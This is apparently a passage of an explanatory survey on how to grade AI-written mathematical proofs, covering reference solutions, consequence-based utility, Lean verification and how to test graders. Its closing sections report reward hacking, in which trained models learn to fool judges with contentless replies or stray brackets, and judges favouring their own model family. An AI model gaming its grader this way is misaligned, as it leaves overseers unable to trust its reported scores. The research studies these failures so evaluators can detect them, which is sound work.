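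The researchers describe the affected models as small, but Kimi-K2.5 is one of them and has about a trillion parameters, so size can't be the whole explanation. The prompt also matters. Qwen3.5-27B's informed kappa rose from 0.30 to 0.41 with the prompt from Ma and colleagues' ProofGrader, though it was still below the model's blind result.

The losses also mostly disappeared on a second set of 200 solutions, in which a model had planted the errors. Of the eight judges tested on this set with and without the materials, six did better with them, GPT-4o did equally badly either way, and Kimi-K2.5 did slightly worse with them. This set favours judges that have the materials, because its target grades come directly from the marking scheme. But the losses on the first set may not be typical, since it had only 48 solutions.

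The direction of the blind judges' bias is harder to reconcile with the earlier results. All six blind judges in ProofBench were too generous, while most of the blind judges here were too harsh. GPT-5 judged in both studies, and its blind grades averaged 1.03 points too high in ProofBench and 0.56 points too low on the USAMO solutions. With both materials, its grades averaged 0.30 points too high in ProofBench and 0.98 points too high on the USAMO solutions.

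The kind of proof probably explains part of this. Most proofs in ProofBench achieved little, and a blind judge could easily mistake them for real progress. The USAMO solutions were largely correct apart from the planted errors. A blind judge that found a serious error might give the whole proof very few points, while the scheme would still credit the sound parts. The prompts also differed. Blind judges therefore often overrate weak proofs, but not always, so an evaluator can't correct their scores by subtracting a fixed number of points.

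### Whether weak judges gain most

The clearest evidence that references help weak judges more comes from comparing solutions in pairs. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, asked judges to choose the better of two responses and counted how often they agreed with people. Eleven open models used references written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o also judged the same responses using references of its own. Some of the results were:

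| Judge | Agreement, no reference | Agreement, with reference |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 61.2% | 69.6% |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 63.7% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 80.1% | 84.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| GPT-4o | 86.8% | 87.6% |

References removed 22% to 27% of the disagreements for the first four judges and 2% to 7% for the last three. Strong judges have less room to improve, but that doesn't fully explain the pattern.

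The GPT-4o result is a weak test because the references contained only what GPT-4o could already produce. Shi and colleagues therefore had a person improve 23 of the references for a set of 319 deliberately misleading comparisons. GPT-4o's agreement on this set was 85.4% with no reference, 86.8% with its own references, and 88.4% with the 23 improved references included. But all 23 came from cases that GPT-4o had previously judged wrongly, where a change was much more likely to help than to hurt, so the last increase probably overstates the value of a human reference.

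The instructions for using the reference also mattered. With an older prompt that included the reference but little guidance on using it, the eleven open models averaged 74.0%, against 72.3% for the corresponding prompt without a reference. Instructions to check facts against the reference and compare each response with it raised the average from 73.7% to 79.1%. Even references from models much weaker than GPT-4o helped a little.

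Most of these comparisons covered following instructions, summarizing documents and general conversation, and included little mathematics. The results for mathematical proofs are mixed. In ProofBench, the marking scheme helped the two weakest blind judges, GPT-4o and R1, more than it helped o3 and GPT-5. With only a reference solution, GPT-4o improved the most of the six judges and R1 the least. On the USAMO solutions, the weaker judges were the most likely to lose accuracy.

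The difference may come from how the judge has to use the reference. Choosing which of two responses is closer to a good reference response takes little expertise. To grade a proof with a scheme, the judge has to follow the proof, the reference and the scheme, and recognize when different steps serve the same purpose. A reference helps a judge most when the judge can do this but couldn't have solved the problem itself. A judge too weak to do this may just look for familiar phrases.

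Training can apparently improve a judge's use of the materials. The researchers who tested the USAMO solutions trained two small models on their machine-made examples, which included both blind and informed grading. With the materials, the kappa of Qwen3.5-9B rose from 0.02 to 0.35, and its bias fell from +3.23 to +0.27 points. Its blind kappa barely changed, from 0.06 to 0.07. The kappa of the larger Qwen3.5-27B rose from 0.36 to 0.47 with the materials and stayed close to zero without them. The test proofs may have resembled the training proofs, so the gains could be smaller on unfamiliar problems.

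Partial credit is still hard to assign accurately, even for better general models. In *RealMath-Eval*, a June 2026 test on student work, Gemini 3 Pro was at least 2 marks away from the expert on 28.7% of answers, and GPT-5.2 on 41.1%. No judge matched the expert's mark exactly on more than 38% of answers. The researchers classified the causes of the largest disagreements, and the most common, at 40.6%, was misjudging how serious an error was. Judges often gave credit for follow-on reasoning that the student had not written. The test did not compare grading with and without a reference, so it can't show how much worse the judges would have done without one.

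The comparisons of judges with and without a reference stop at models from spring 2026, so they don't include the strongest current ones. As models get better at solving problems, a reference solution should add less, because the judge can work out a solution for itself. A marking scheme may remain useful for longer, because it records how many points the examiners chose to give each part of a proof, which a judge can't discover by solving the problem.

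## Judging solutions when no solution is known

Someone must solve a problem before anyone can write a reference solution or a marking scheme for it. When a model proposes a proof of an open conjecture, an evaluator has nothing to compare it with. Voting among several attempts also helps little, because it could show that most of them claim the conjecture is true, but not that any of their proofs is sound.

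A judge can still assess a solution without a reference, but it is least reliable on problems it can't solve. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT models 200 conjectures picked at random from recent papers. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and fresh copies of the same models approved 84% of them. No expert checked them, so nobody knows how many are right. *UQ* (2025), a test built from unsolved questions, uses model reviewers mainly to rule out wrong answers, not to establish that an answer is right.

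Even when a research problem has a known solution, that solution may be a poor standard of comparison. Jenne and colleagues describe First Proof, a test whose second batch had ten research problems with unpublished solutions. On three of them, the models' argument differed from the known one.

### Testing a solution by what it helps to solve

Mathematicians sometimes assess a claim by its consequences. Long before anyone proved the Riemann hypothesis, for example, they had derived many results from it. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, apply a similar idea to solutions. They assume that a right solution contains a method that also works on similar problems, and that a wrong one usually doesn't. Their method, Consequence-Based Utility, has four steps:

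1. Collect a few problems that are closely related to the original and have known answers.
2. Show a model, the solver, the original problem with one candidate solution, and ask it to solve a related problem.
3. Repeat this many times for each related problem and check the final answers.
4. Average the results to get the candidate's utility, then do the same for the other candidates.

With n related problems and T attempts at each, the utility of candidate C is

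U(C) = (1 ÷ nT) Σᵢ Σₜ vᵢₜ, with i running from 1 to n and t from 1 to T.

Here vᵢₜ is 1 if attempt t at related problem i gives the right answer and 0 otherwise.

For the octagon, the related problems could ask how many diagonals a 10-sided polygon has (35) and how many a 12-sided polygon has (54). Suppose a weak solver tries each problem eight times with each example. The results below are invented.

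| Example shown to the solver | Right, 10 sides | Right, 12 sides | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 13/16 = 0.81 |
| Solution C | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5/16 = 0.31 |
| Solution D | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 3/16 = 0.19 |

A's method is easy to reuse. The 10 vertices form 45 pairs, and removing the 10 sides leaves 35 diagonals. C contains nothing the solver can adapt, so the solver has to rely on its own ability. D is easy to imitate, but a solver that copies D's mistake gets 10 × 7 = 70.

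Unlike voting, Consequence-Based Utility can separate C from A, because 20 is the wrong answer to both related problems. But it also ranks C above D here, although D contains most of a sound argument. Utility measures how much a solution helps the solver, not how much of its reasoning is correct.

One of Son and colleagues' own problems asks for a number associated with the algebraic structure D₈. A correct solution shows that this number counts the structure's left cells, which are certain parts of it, and gets 11,504. A wrong solution also reaches the left cells but confuses them with different objects and answers 170. A related problem asks the same question about another structure, E₇, where a solver that copied the confusion would again count the wrong objects.

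### Results on research problems

Son and colleagues tested the method on ExpertMath, a set of 192 problems written by university faculty, made up of 70 original problems and 122 related ones. Thirty-eight of the originals were too hard for any of the models they tried. Each original came with nine solutions by models, four right and five wrong, and reviewers had checked both the answers and the derivations.

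Four open models each evaluated the solutions both as a blind judge giving scores from 1 to 10 and as the solver in Consequence-Based Utility. Both methods used 64 runs per solution and generated similar amounts of text. The table shows how often the top-ranked solution was right, and how often a right solution scored higher than a wrong one, with ties counting as half.

| Model | Top choice right, judge | Top choice right, utility | Right above wrong, judge | Right above wrong, utility |
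|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67.2% | 76.3% | 71.4% | 79.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 72.1% | 74.6% | 69.0% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 61.3% | 75.8% | 65.8% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 62.6% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 71.4% |

For GPT-OSS-120B, the gain in top choices is about six more problems out of 70. Chance could explain some of that gain, but all four models improved on both measures. The judge did better than utility in one comparison using Qwen3-235B, where the judge's five highest-ranked solutions included 80.0% of the right ones, against 74.2% for utility.

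The largest gain was on solutions by human experts, who often wrote only a brief sketch. GPT-OSS-120B scored the expert's solution above the average wrong solution on 49% of problems as a judge and on 83% with utility. Son and colleagues suggest that judges give too much weight to length and conventional formatting.

They also examined 112 wrong solutions that scored above average when GPT-OSS-120B judged them but below average on utility. Of these, 71% skipped steps that a reader would need to reconstruct the argument. A polished summary can persuade a judge even if it gives a solver little help.

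Utility and the judge's score contain partly different information. For Qwen3-235B, a simple classifier identified correct solutions with about 73% accuracy using utility alone and about 80% using both scores.

### When helpfulness and correctness differ

A wrong solution can help if its method is sound and only a final calculation is wrong. Suppose a solution follows A exactly but ends with "28 − 8 = 21". A solver could learn the method from it and subtract correctly on the related problems. A capable solver may also notice and fix an error in the method, or ignore the example and use its own method.

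A correct solution can be unhelpful if it doesn't generalize. For example, someone could prove that an octagon has 20 diagonals by listing them all and checking that none is missing. The proof would be complete, but it would be little help in counting the diagonals of a 12-sided polygon. A research solution that depends on a special property of one structure would have the same problem.

This seems to happen often. With Qwen3-235B as the solver, only 52% of the models' correct solutions had above-average utility for their problem, whereas the judge scored 90% of them above average. Utility was much better at screening out wrong solutions. Between 8% and 14% of wrong solutions had above-average utility, depending on which of the four solvers was used, whereas each of the two Qwen judges scored 53% above average. Ties may partly explain both results. If a solver fails every related problem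 whatever example it sees, all the candidates score 0 and none is above average.

Examples can also distract a solver. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that showing reasoning models good worked solutions to similar problems lowered their accuracy on AIME 2025 and GPQA, and that more examples lowered it further. A ranking of candidate solutions can still be correct if they all distract the solver about equally. But a low utility doesn't show that a solution is wrong, and an evaluator should also measure the solver's accuracy with no example.

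The related problems must be hard enough that the solver needs help, but not so hard that it fails even with a good example. On a set of contest problems, much easier than research problems, GPT-OSS-20B's top choice was right 93.5% of the time when it acted as a judge and 85.6% of the time when it ranked solutions by utility. The solver could often answer the related problems without using the candidate solution.

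The method's main limitation is that it needs answers to the related problems. Son and colleagues paid about $600 for each package of an original problem, its related problems and their solutions, and they acknowledge that getting verified answers this way can be nearly as hard as solving the original. To reduce the cost, they had Gemini 3 Pro write related problems and kept those on which three leading models agreed on the answer. GPT-OSS-20B's top choice was then correct 72.1% of the time with utility and 45.0% of the time as a judge. However, a language model also judged which candidate solutions were correct, so this result is weaker evidence than the one from ExpertMath.

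Every problem in these tests had an answer that somebody knew or that models had agreed on. Son and colleagues leave open problems to future work. For an open problem, it may be hard to find related problems that people have already solved but that still require the new idea.

### Checking a proof by program

In formal checking, a person or a model writes the theorem and its proof, including every definition and step, as code in a language such as Lean. A program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms and the rules of logic. This method doesn't require related problems, a gold solution or a judge's opinion.

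Because Lean can check proofs automatically, models can be graded on large numbers of open problems. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) gave models 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, already stated in Lean, and asked them to prove or disprove each one. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of them on a budget of $50 per conjecture. To prevent cheating by changing a definition or adding the conjecture as an axiom, the grading program compared each submission with a separate copy of the statement and allowed only Lean's three standard axioms.

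The most prominent example is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the zeta function that determines how evenly the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for a referee to read. A day later, Lean's users and developers certified it in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed four things:

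- The formal statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
- The code proves that statement. Two independent programs compared the theorem in the code with the one in Mathlib.
- The proof is valid. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written.

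The extra checkers guard against errors in Lean itself, whose kernel has had at least one soundness bug. Two of them come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. All the checkers read an exported file, so code hidden in the original could not run during checking.

Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that, in his own checks, all 175,187 files compiled and the theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. An independently written kernel also found no errors in the nearly 1.5 million definitions and results behind the theorems. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports running the same kernel in about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Five days after the original release, a team at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which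 also passed Rubinstein's checks.

### What a person must still confirm

Lean's kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. If the definition of "diagonal" included the sides of the octagon, the kernel would accept a proof that there are 28 diagonals.

For the Riemann hypothesis, this part was easy to check. The statement that Sutherland reproduces takes one line:

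if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Here ζ is the zeta function and s is a complex number. The condition s ≠ 1 is there because, by convention, a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, even where mathematicians leave it undefined.

Other statements depend on far more code. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which sets out the four tests used for the Riemann hypothesis, also discusses a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blogger had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them. The post also gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

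Kernels protect against false formal statements, since these have no proof. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because a valid proof of it can be mistaken for a proof of the intended theorem. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found a problem that asked for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which equality holds. The Lean version omitted the second part. According to Xena, OpenAI released 290 mathematical results with Lean code in October 2026, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem at all.

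Expert review doesn't catch every error. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, wrote Lean statements of 50 recent theorems by hand and reviewed each one in depth. Language models then found mistakes in 11 of the Lean statements. For another 7, the models found that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem is false.

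Such omissions also matter for counterexamples. Jenne and colleagues found that some of the models' counterexamples refuted a conjecture only as literally written. One used the trivial group, which has a single element and was probably meant to be excluded. If the Lean statement had the same omission, the kernel would accept the counterexample, and a person would have to decide whether it also refuted the intended conjecture.

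### What the check does not measure

Formal checking gives no partial credit, so a proof with one missing step fails however much it achieves. Adamczewski points out that a model may find a correct argument but be unable to write it in Lean, so a failure doesn't show that the argument was wrong. His test also gives no credit for showing that a conjecture implies a famous open problem, which mathematicians would often consider a valuable result. Browning and colleagues report that Mathlib lacks the definitions needed to state many theorems in fields such as symplectic geometry, so research on those theorems can't yet be checked this way.

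Passing a check doesn't show that a proof is clear, either. Rubinstein has been writing a human-readable guide to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the help of several models. The 22 November draft was 265 pages long and still depended on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove, although the kernels had already accepted the complete formal proof.

The check also doesn't cover an informal text unless someone has translated it faithfully. Translation can expose errors in the text. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) reports that its author asked GPT-5.6 Sol to translate the paper into Lean, and that the attempt revealed gaps several independent AI reviews had missed. But the first Lean version still relied on assumptions the paper had not justified, and the author discovered this only when he compared the two.

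Translating a proof into a formal language can also hide an error by repairing it. In *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples*, van Doorn, Li and Tang (2026) used Aristotle, a system for writing formal proofs, to translate a proof by ChatGPT into Lean. Lean's kernel accepted the result. The researchers noticed only afterwards that a key step in ChatGPT's proof was wrong. A rule that should have given every number a different pair sometimes gave two numbers the same one. When they translated the Lean proof back into ordinary mathematics, they found that Aristotle had replaced the rule with one that worked.

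Solution C could benefit in the same way. Its claim about choosing 3 things from 6 is true, so a Lean proof could establish it by computing both numbers separately. The kernel would accept that proof, even though C itself contains no argument.

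## Testing a grader before relying on it

A grader that matches experts on one collection of solutions can do much worse on another, so an evaluator should test it on the kind of work it will grade. The test has five steps:

1. Draw solutions like those the grader will mark.
2. Have two experts mark them independently.
3. Measure how closely the experts agree.
4. Compare the grader with the experts, and with a trivial rule that ignores what the solutions say.
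5. Read the solutions on which the grader and the experts differ most.

### Drawing the solutions

The sample should resemble the real workload in its problems, the models that wrote the solutions, and the share of solutions that are correct. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes two test sets for proof judges. Correct proofs are scarcer in the harder set, and they come from stronger models.

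Suppose a grader makes the right decision on 90% of correct solutions and on 90% of flawed ones. Out of 1,000 solutions, it would pass these:

| Share of solutions that are correct | Correct solutions passed | Flawed solutions passed | Share of passes that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 360 | 60 | 14% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 92% |

The grader is equally good in every row, but when only one solution in ten is correct, half of the solutions it passes are wrong. The share of correct solutions varies this much in real samples. Guo and colleagues found sound reasoning in 39.7% of the solutions to their competition problems. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), an early test on the 2025 USAMO, found one perfect solution among 168 attempts by the seven weaker models.

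In general, if p is the share of solutions that are correct, s the share of correct ones that the grader passes and f the share of flawed ones that it passes, then

share of passes that are correct = ps ÷ [ps + (1 − p)f].

An evaluator can therefore add correct solutions to the sample to measure s precisely, then use the real value of p in the formula.

If the workload may include faulty problems, the sample should include some too. *QEDBENCH* describes a problem that asked for a proof of an "if and only if" statement that is false in one direction. Advanced models gave a counterexample, but the judges deducted marks for not proving the statement. On another false statement, human graders gave 0 to attempted proofs that the judges rewarded.

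### Marking them twice

The two experts should not see each other's marks, the grader's marks or the name of the model that wrote each solution. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov and colleagues held a trial run on three older problems to clear up misunderstandings, then had two judges mark every solution against an agreed scheme. Guo and colleagues instead passed each label through three rounds of review by different experts. Successive reviews can correct mistakes, but they don't show how often experts agree when they work separately.

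After a calibration phase, Ma and colleagues gave 41% of the ProofBench solutions to more than one expert and settled disagreements by discussion. Before the discussion, the experts' marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. The two experts in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* had a weighted kappa of 0.76. Their marks were within one point on 85% of the solutions but identical on only 58%, so it would be unreasonable to expect a grader to match an expert exactly.

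A coarser scale can reduce disagreement. Mahdavi and colleagues expected marks from 0 to 7 to be less consistent, so they had people grade IMO Shortlist solutions on a four-level scale.

Agreement between the experts shows how well a grader could reasonably do. ProofGrader, taking the median of five runs, came within one point of the human mark 77.7% of the time, about 10 percentage points less often than the experts came within one point of each other. Even this comparison slightly favours the grader, because marks that experts have settled by discussion should contain less random variation than one person's marks and so be easier to match. A fairer method is to compare the grader with each expert separately and average the two results.

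### Comparing the grader with a trivial rule

Some agreement takes no skill at all. On Mahdavi and colleagues' contest solutions, as noted earlier, always giving the most common grade came within one point of the human mark more often than their blind grader did. They also report how far the human marks were from their own average, which gives the error of another trivial rule, always giving the average grade:

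| | Within one point, 2025 contests | Error, 2025 contests | Within one point, IMO Shortlist | Error, IMO Shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind grader | 32% | 2.32 | 50% | 1.76 |
| Always the most common grade | 56% | – | 31% | – |
| Always the average grade | – | 1.87 | – | 1.68 |

On the Shortlist, the blind grader beats the trivial rule of giving every solution the same grade on one measure and loses to it on the other, so an evaluator should compare the grader with whichever fixed grade does best on each measure. The grader can rank solutions, which a fixed grade can't, but anyone who needs accurate marks would have done better with the fixed grade. The contest figures understate how well the rule does, because the researchers had removed most of the solutions that scored 0.

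A grader could look accurate just by recognizing hard problems and giving every solution the usual grade for its problem. On four of the six problems in *Proof or Bluff?*, for example, no model averaged more than 0.6 points out of 7. Comparing solutions to the same problem, as Ma and colleagues do, removes this advantage.

### Reading the largest disagreements

A large disagreement between the grader and the marks may come from a fault in the grader, such as ProofGrader's tendency to penalize one error twice, or from a fault in the marks. For example, Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, checked 300 answers that judges had accepted but a program had labelled wrong, and found that the program had misread 17 of them.

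An evaluator who changes the prompt to fix a fault needs fresh solutions for the next test, because the new prompt may only suit the solutions that revealed the fault. The choice of prompt can affect a grader's results considerably. On the 48 USAMO solutions in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's kappa ranged from 0.55 to 0.66 across three prompts.

### How much a small test can show

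Suppose a grader comes within one point of the experts on 41 of 48 solutions, or 85%. The standard error is

√(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 48) ≈ 0.052,

and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, from 75% to 95%. The grader could be clearly worse than a human or clearly better. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way would take about 196 solutions.

Those figures assume the solutions are independent, but 48 solutions to six problems are not. A grader that misunderstands one problem may misjudge all eight solutions to it. If results on the same problem have a correlation of 0.2, the 48 solutions carry about as much information as 48 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.2) = 20 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 16 points either way. Adding problems therefore narrows the interval more than adding solutions to the same problems.

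### Planting errors

An evaluator can add errors to correct solutions instead of waiting for models to make them. Researchers produced the 48 USAMO solutions this way, starting from reference solutions and marking schemes for six problems. For each solution, they drew a target grade at random, then added errors that would bring the grade down to it, such as applying a lemma without justification. Errors in fundamental steps lost more points because later steps depended on those steps. Two experts then marked the resulting solutions.

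This method shows which kinds of error a grader misses, since the evaluator knows what each solution contains. But planted errors differ from the ones models make. Changing Solution A's "8 of these pairs are sides" to "7" gives a wrong answer of 21 in an otherwise sound argument. No such small change to A produces C, which has no argument, or D, which uses another method. Human judges in *Proof or Bluff?* often traced failures to a fundamentally wrong strategy, which is hard to plant in a correct solution. Random target grades also produce a larger share of middling solutions than models usually write.

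Errors planted by a model may be even easier to detect. The same researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 make a second set of flawed solutions, and judges' kappa averaged 0.07 higher on its USAMO solutions than on the human-made ones. They left that model out of the evaluation in case it favoured its own work. Planted errors are most useful as an additional test, with results reported separately from those on natural solutions.

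### Repeating the runs

A grader may give the same solution different marks on different runs, so the test should use as many runs as the evaluator will use in practice. Ma and colleagues ran o3 five times on each proof and combined the marks in three ways:

| | Error | Within one point | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run, average | 0.981 | 75.5% | 0.509 |
| Mean of five | 0.940 | 69.7% | 0.578 |
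| Median of five | 0.926 | 77.7% | 0.540 |
| Most common of five | 0.926 | 75.6% | 0.523 |

The mean ranked proofs best but came within one point of the human mark less often than a single run did, probably because a mean can be fractional. For example, a mean of 5.8 is more than one point away from a human mark of 7, while a single mark of 6 is not. The median suits an evaluator who needs marks, and the mean suits one who needs a ranking.

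As with repeated checks of a proof, repetition can't correct an error that recurs on every run.

### Favouring a model's own family

A judge may favour solutions by models from its own family. Measuring this bias requires human marks, because those solutions may in fact be better. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov and colleagues measured the gap between each judge's marks and human marks, then compared that gap for solutions by OpenAI models and by other models. By this measure, OpenAI's o4-mini gave the OpenAI solutions 41.3% more points, Claude 3.7 gave them 8.1% more, and OpenAI's o3-mini gave them 3.7% fewer. These models are old, and o3-mini and Claude 3.7 were poor graders, inflating some total scores by a factor of up to 22.

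The ProofBench results allow a closer look. Each number is a judge's average mark minus the human mark:

| Judge | o3's proofs | Gemini's proofs | R1's proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | −0.37 | +0.31 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.09 | +1.42 | +0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.23 | +0.96 | +0.99 |

Gemini's +1.42 overstates its favouritism, because all three judges overrated Gemini's proofs. Some judges are also more generous than others. The three own-family results average +0.68, and the other six average +0.30. Each judge and each set of proofs has equal weight in both averages, so subtracting one from the other cancels those differences and leaves an own-family advantage of about 0.38 points.

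An evaluator comparing models should use a judge from a family that isn't competing, or check the bias for each family separately.

### When models train against the grader

Passing all these tests shows that a grader works on ordinary solutions, but using the grader to train a model changes the solutions the model writes. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. If the grader wrongly accepts some kind of flawed solution, the model can learn to produce that kind more often.

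Wang trained small models on GSM8K's school math problems, using scores from judges that saw no reference. The results below are for a model with 0.5 billion parameters. The first column of figures shows the probability, before training, that the judge scored a correct solution above a wrong one.

| Judge | Ranking accuracy before training | Solutions the judge accepts | Solutions with right answers |
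|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 76% | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84% | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Better judges were harder to fool, so testing beforehand is worthwhile. But even the 7B judge's rate of accepting wrong answers rose from 16% to 47%. The errors could look ordinary. The 7B judge accepted one solution by a larger model in which every step was right until the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. Rewarding correct answers instead raised that larger model's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, while the 0.5B model's gain was small enough to be due to chance.

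Adding judges may not stop wrong answers from being accepted. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on its own verdicts, with its written reasoning suppressed to keep accuracy low. Its acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94% while its accuracy stayed near 20%. A panel of three model families that all had to agree still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%. When the model reasoned normally and made fewer errors, the gap between acceptance and accuracy was much smaller.

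Making the judge commit to its own answer before assessing the solution cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2%. This method works only if the judge can solve the problem. It also checks only the answer, so Solution C would still pass.

A grader can be fooled even when it has the reference answer. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a model against judges that compared its answers with the reference answer. The six judges they measured had balanced accuracies of 0.93 to 0.99 on the model's ordinary answers, yet some accepted replies with no mathematical content. Such replies were very rare, so the researchers first taught the model to produce a few. It then learned to exploit the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 on easy ones. In three runs without that preparation, the model did not exploit the judge.

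Accuracy was a poor guide to the risk. A judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, and one with 93.3% in only one. A better guide was the expected number of times per training step that the model would earn a reward for a given kind of empty reply:

exposure = solutions per step × share that are of this kind × share of those the judge accepts.

A type of solution's exposure is the number of times it is expected to fool the judge per training step. With 256 solutions per step, a type that makes up 2% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3. In all 12 runs in which the model exploited the judge, the type with the highest exposure was the first to dominate the model's outputs. An evaluator should therefore test the judge on samples from the model that will be trained, including its strangest outputs.

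Graders with marking schemes have also produced real improvements. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, compared a reward based on problem-specific marking schemes with one based only on final answers. They counted an AIME problem as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts had a right answer and sound reasoning. The marking schemes raised the share solved from 26.7% to 62.6% and cut "miracle steps", sudden jumps to the right answer like Solution C's, by 71%. In Qu and colleagues' work on olympiad proofs, scores on two separate benchmarks rose along with the training reward.

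These successes don't show that marking schemes prevent exploitation, since none of these experiments trained a model against the same judge with and without a marking scheme. The training method also matters. Wang and Lyu and colleagues both omitted the usual penalty for moving far from the starting model. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model trained without such limits learned to fool a small judge with excess brackets and tags. Either that penalty or a newer alternative largely prevented this.

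With any grader, developers need a second check that isn't part of the reward. For problems with known answers, this can be a hidden answer check like Zhou's. For proofs, experts can periodically mark new samples. If the grader's scores rise but scores on the second check don't, the model is probably learning to exploit the grader.

Shao and colleagues kept retraining their grader on new proofs as their proof-writing model improved. They also used that grader to measure some of the model's progress, which could have hidden errors the two shared, so the experts' marks on the model's competition proofs are stronger evidence.
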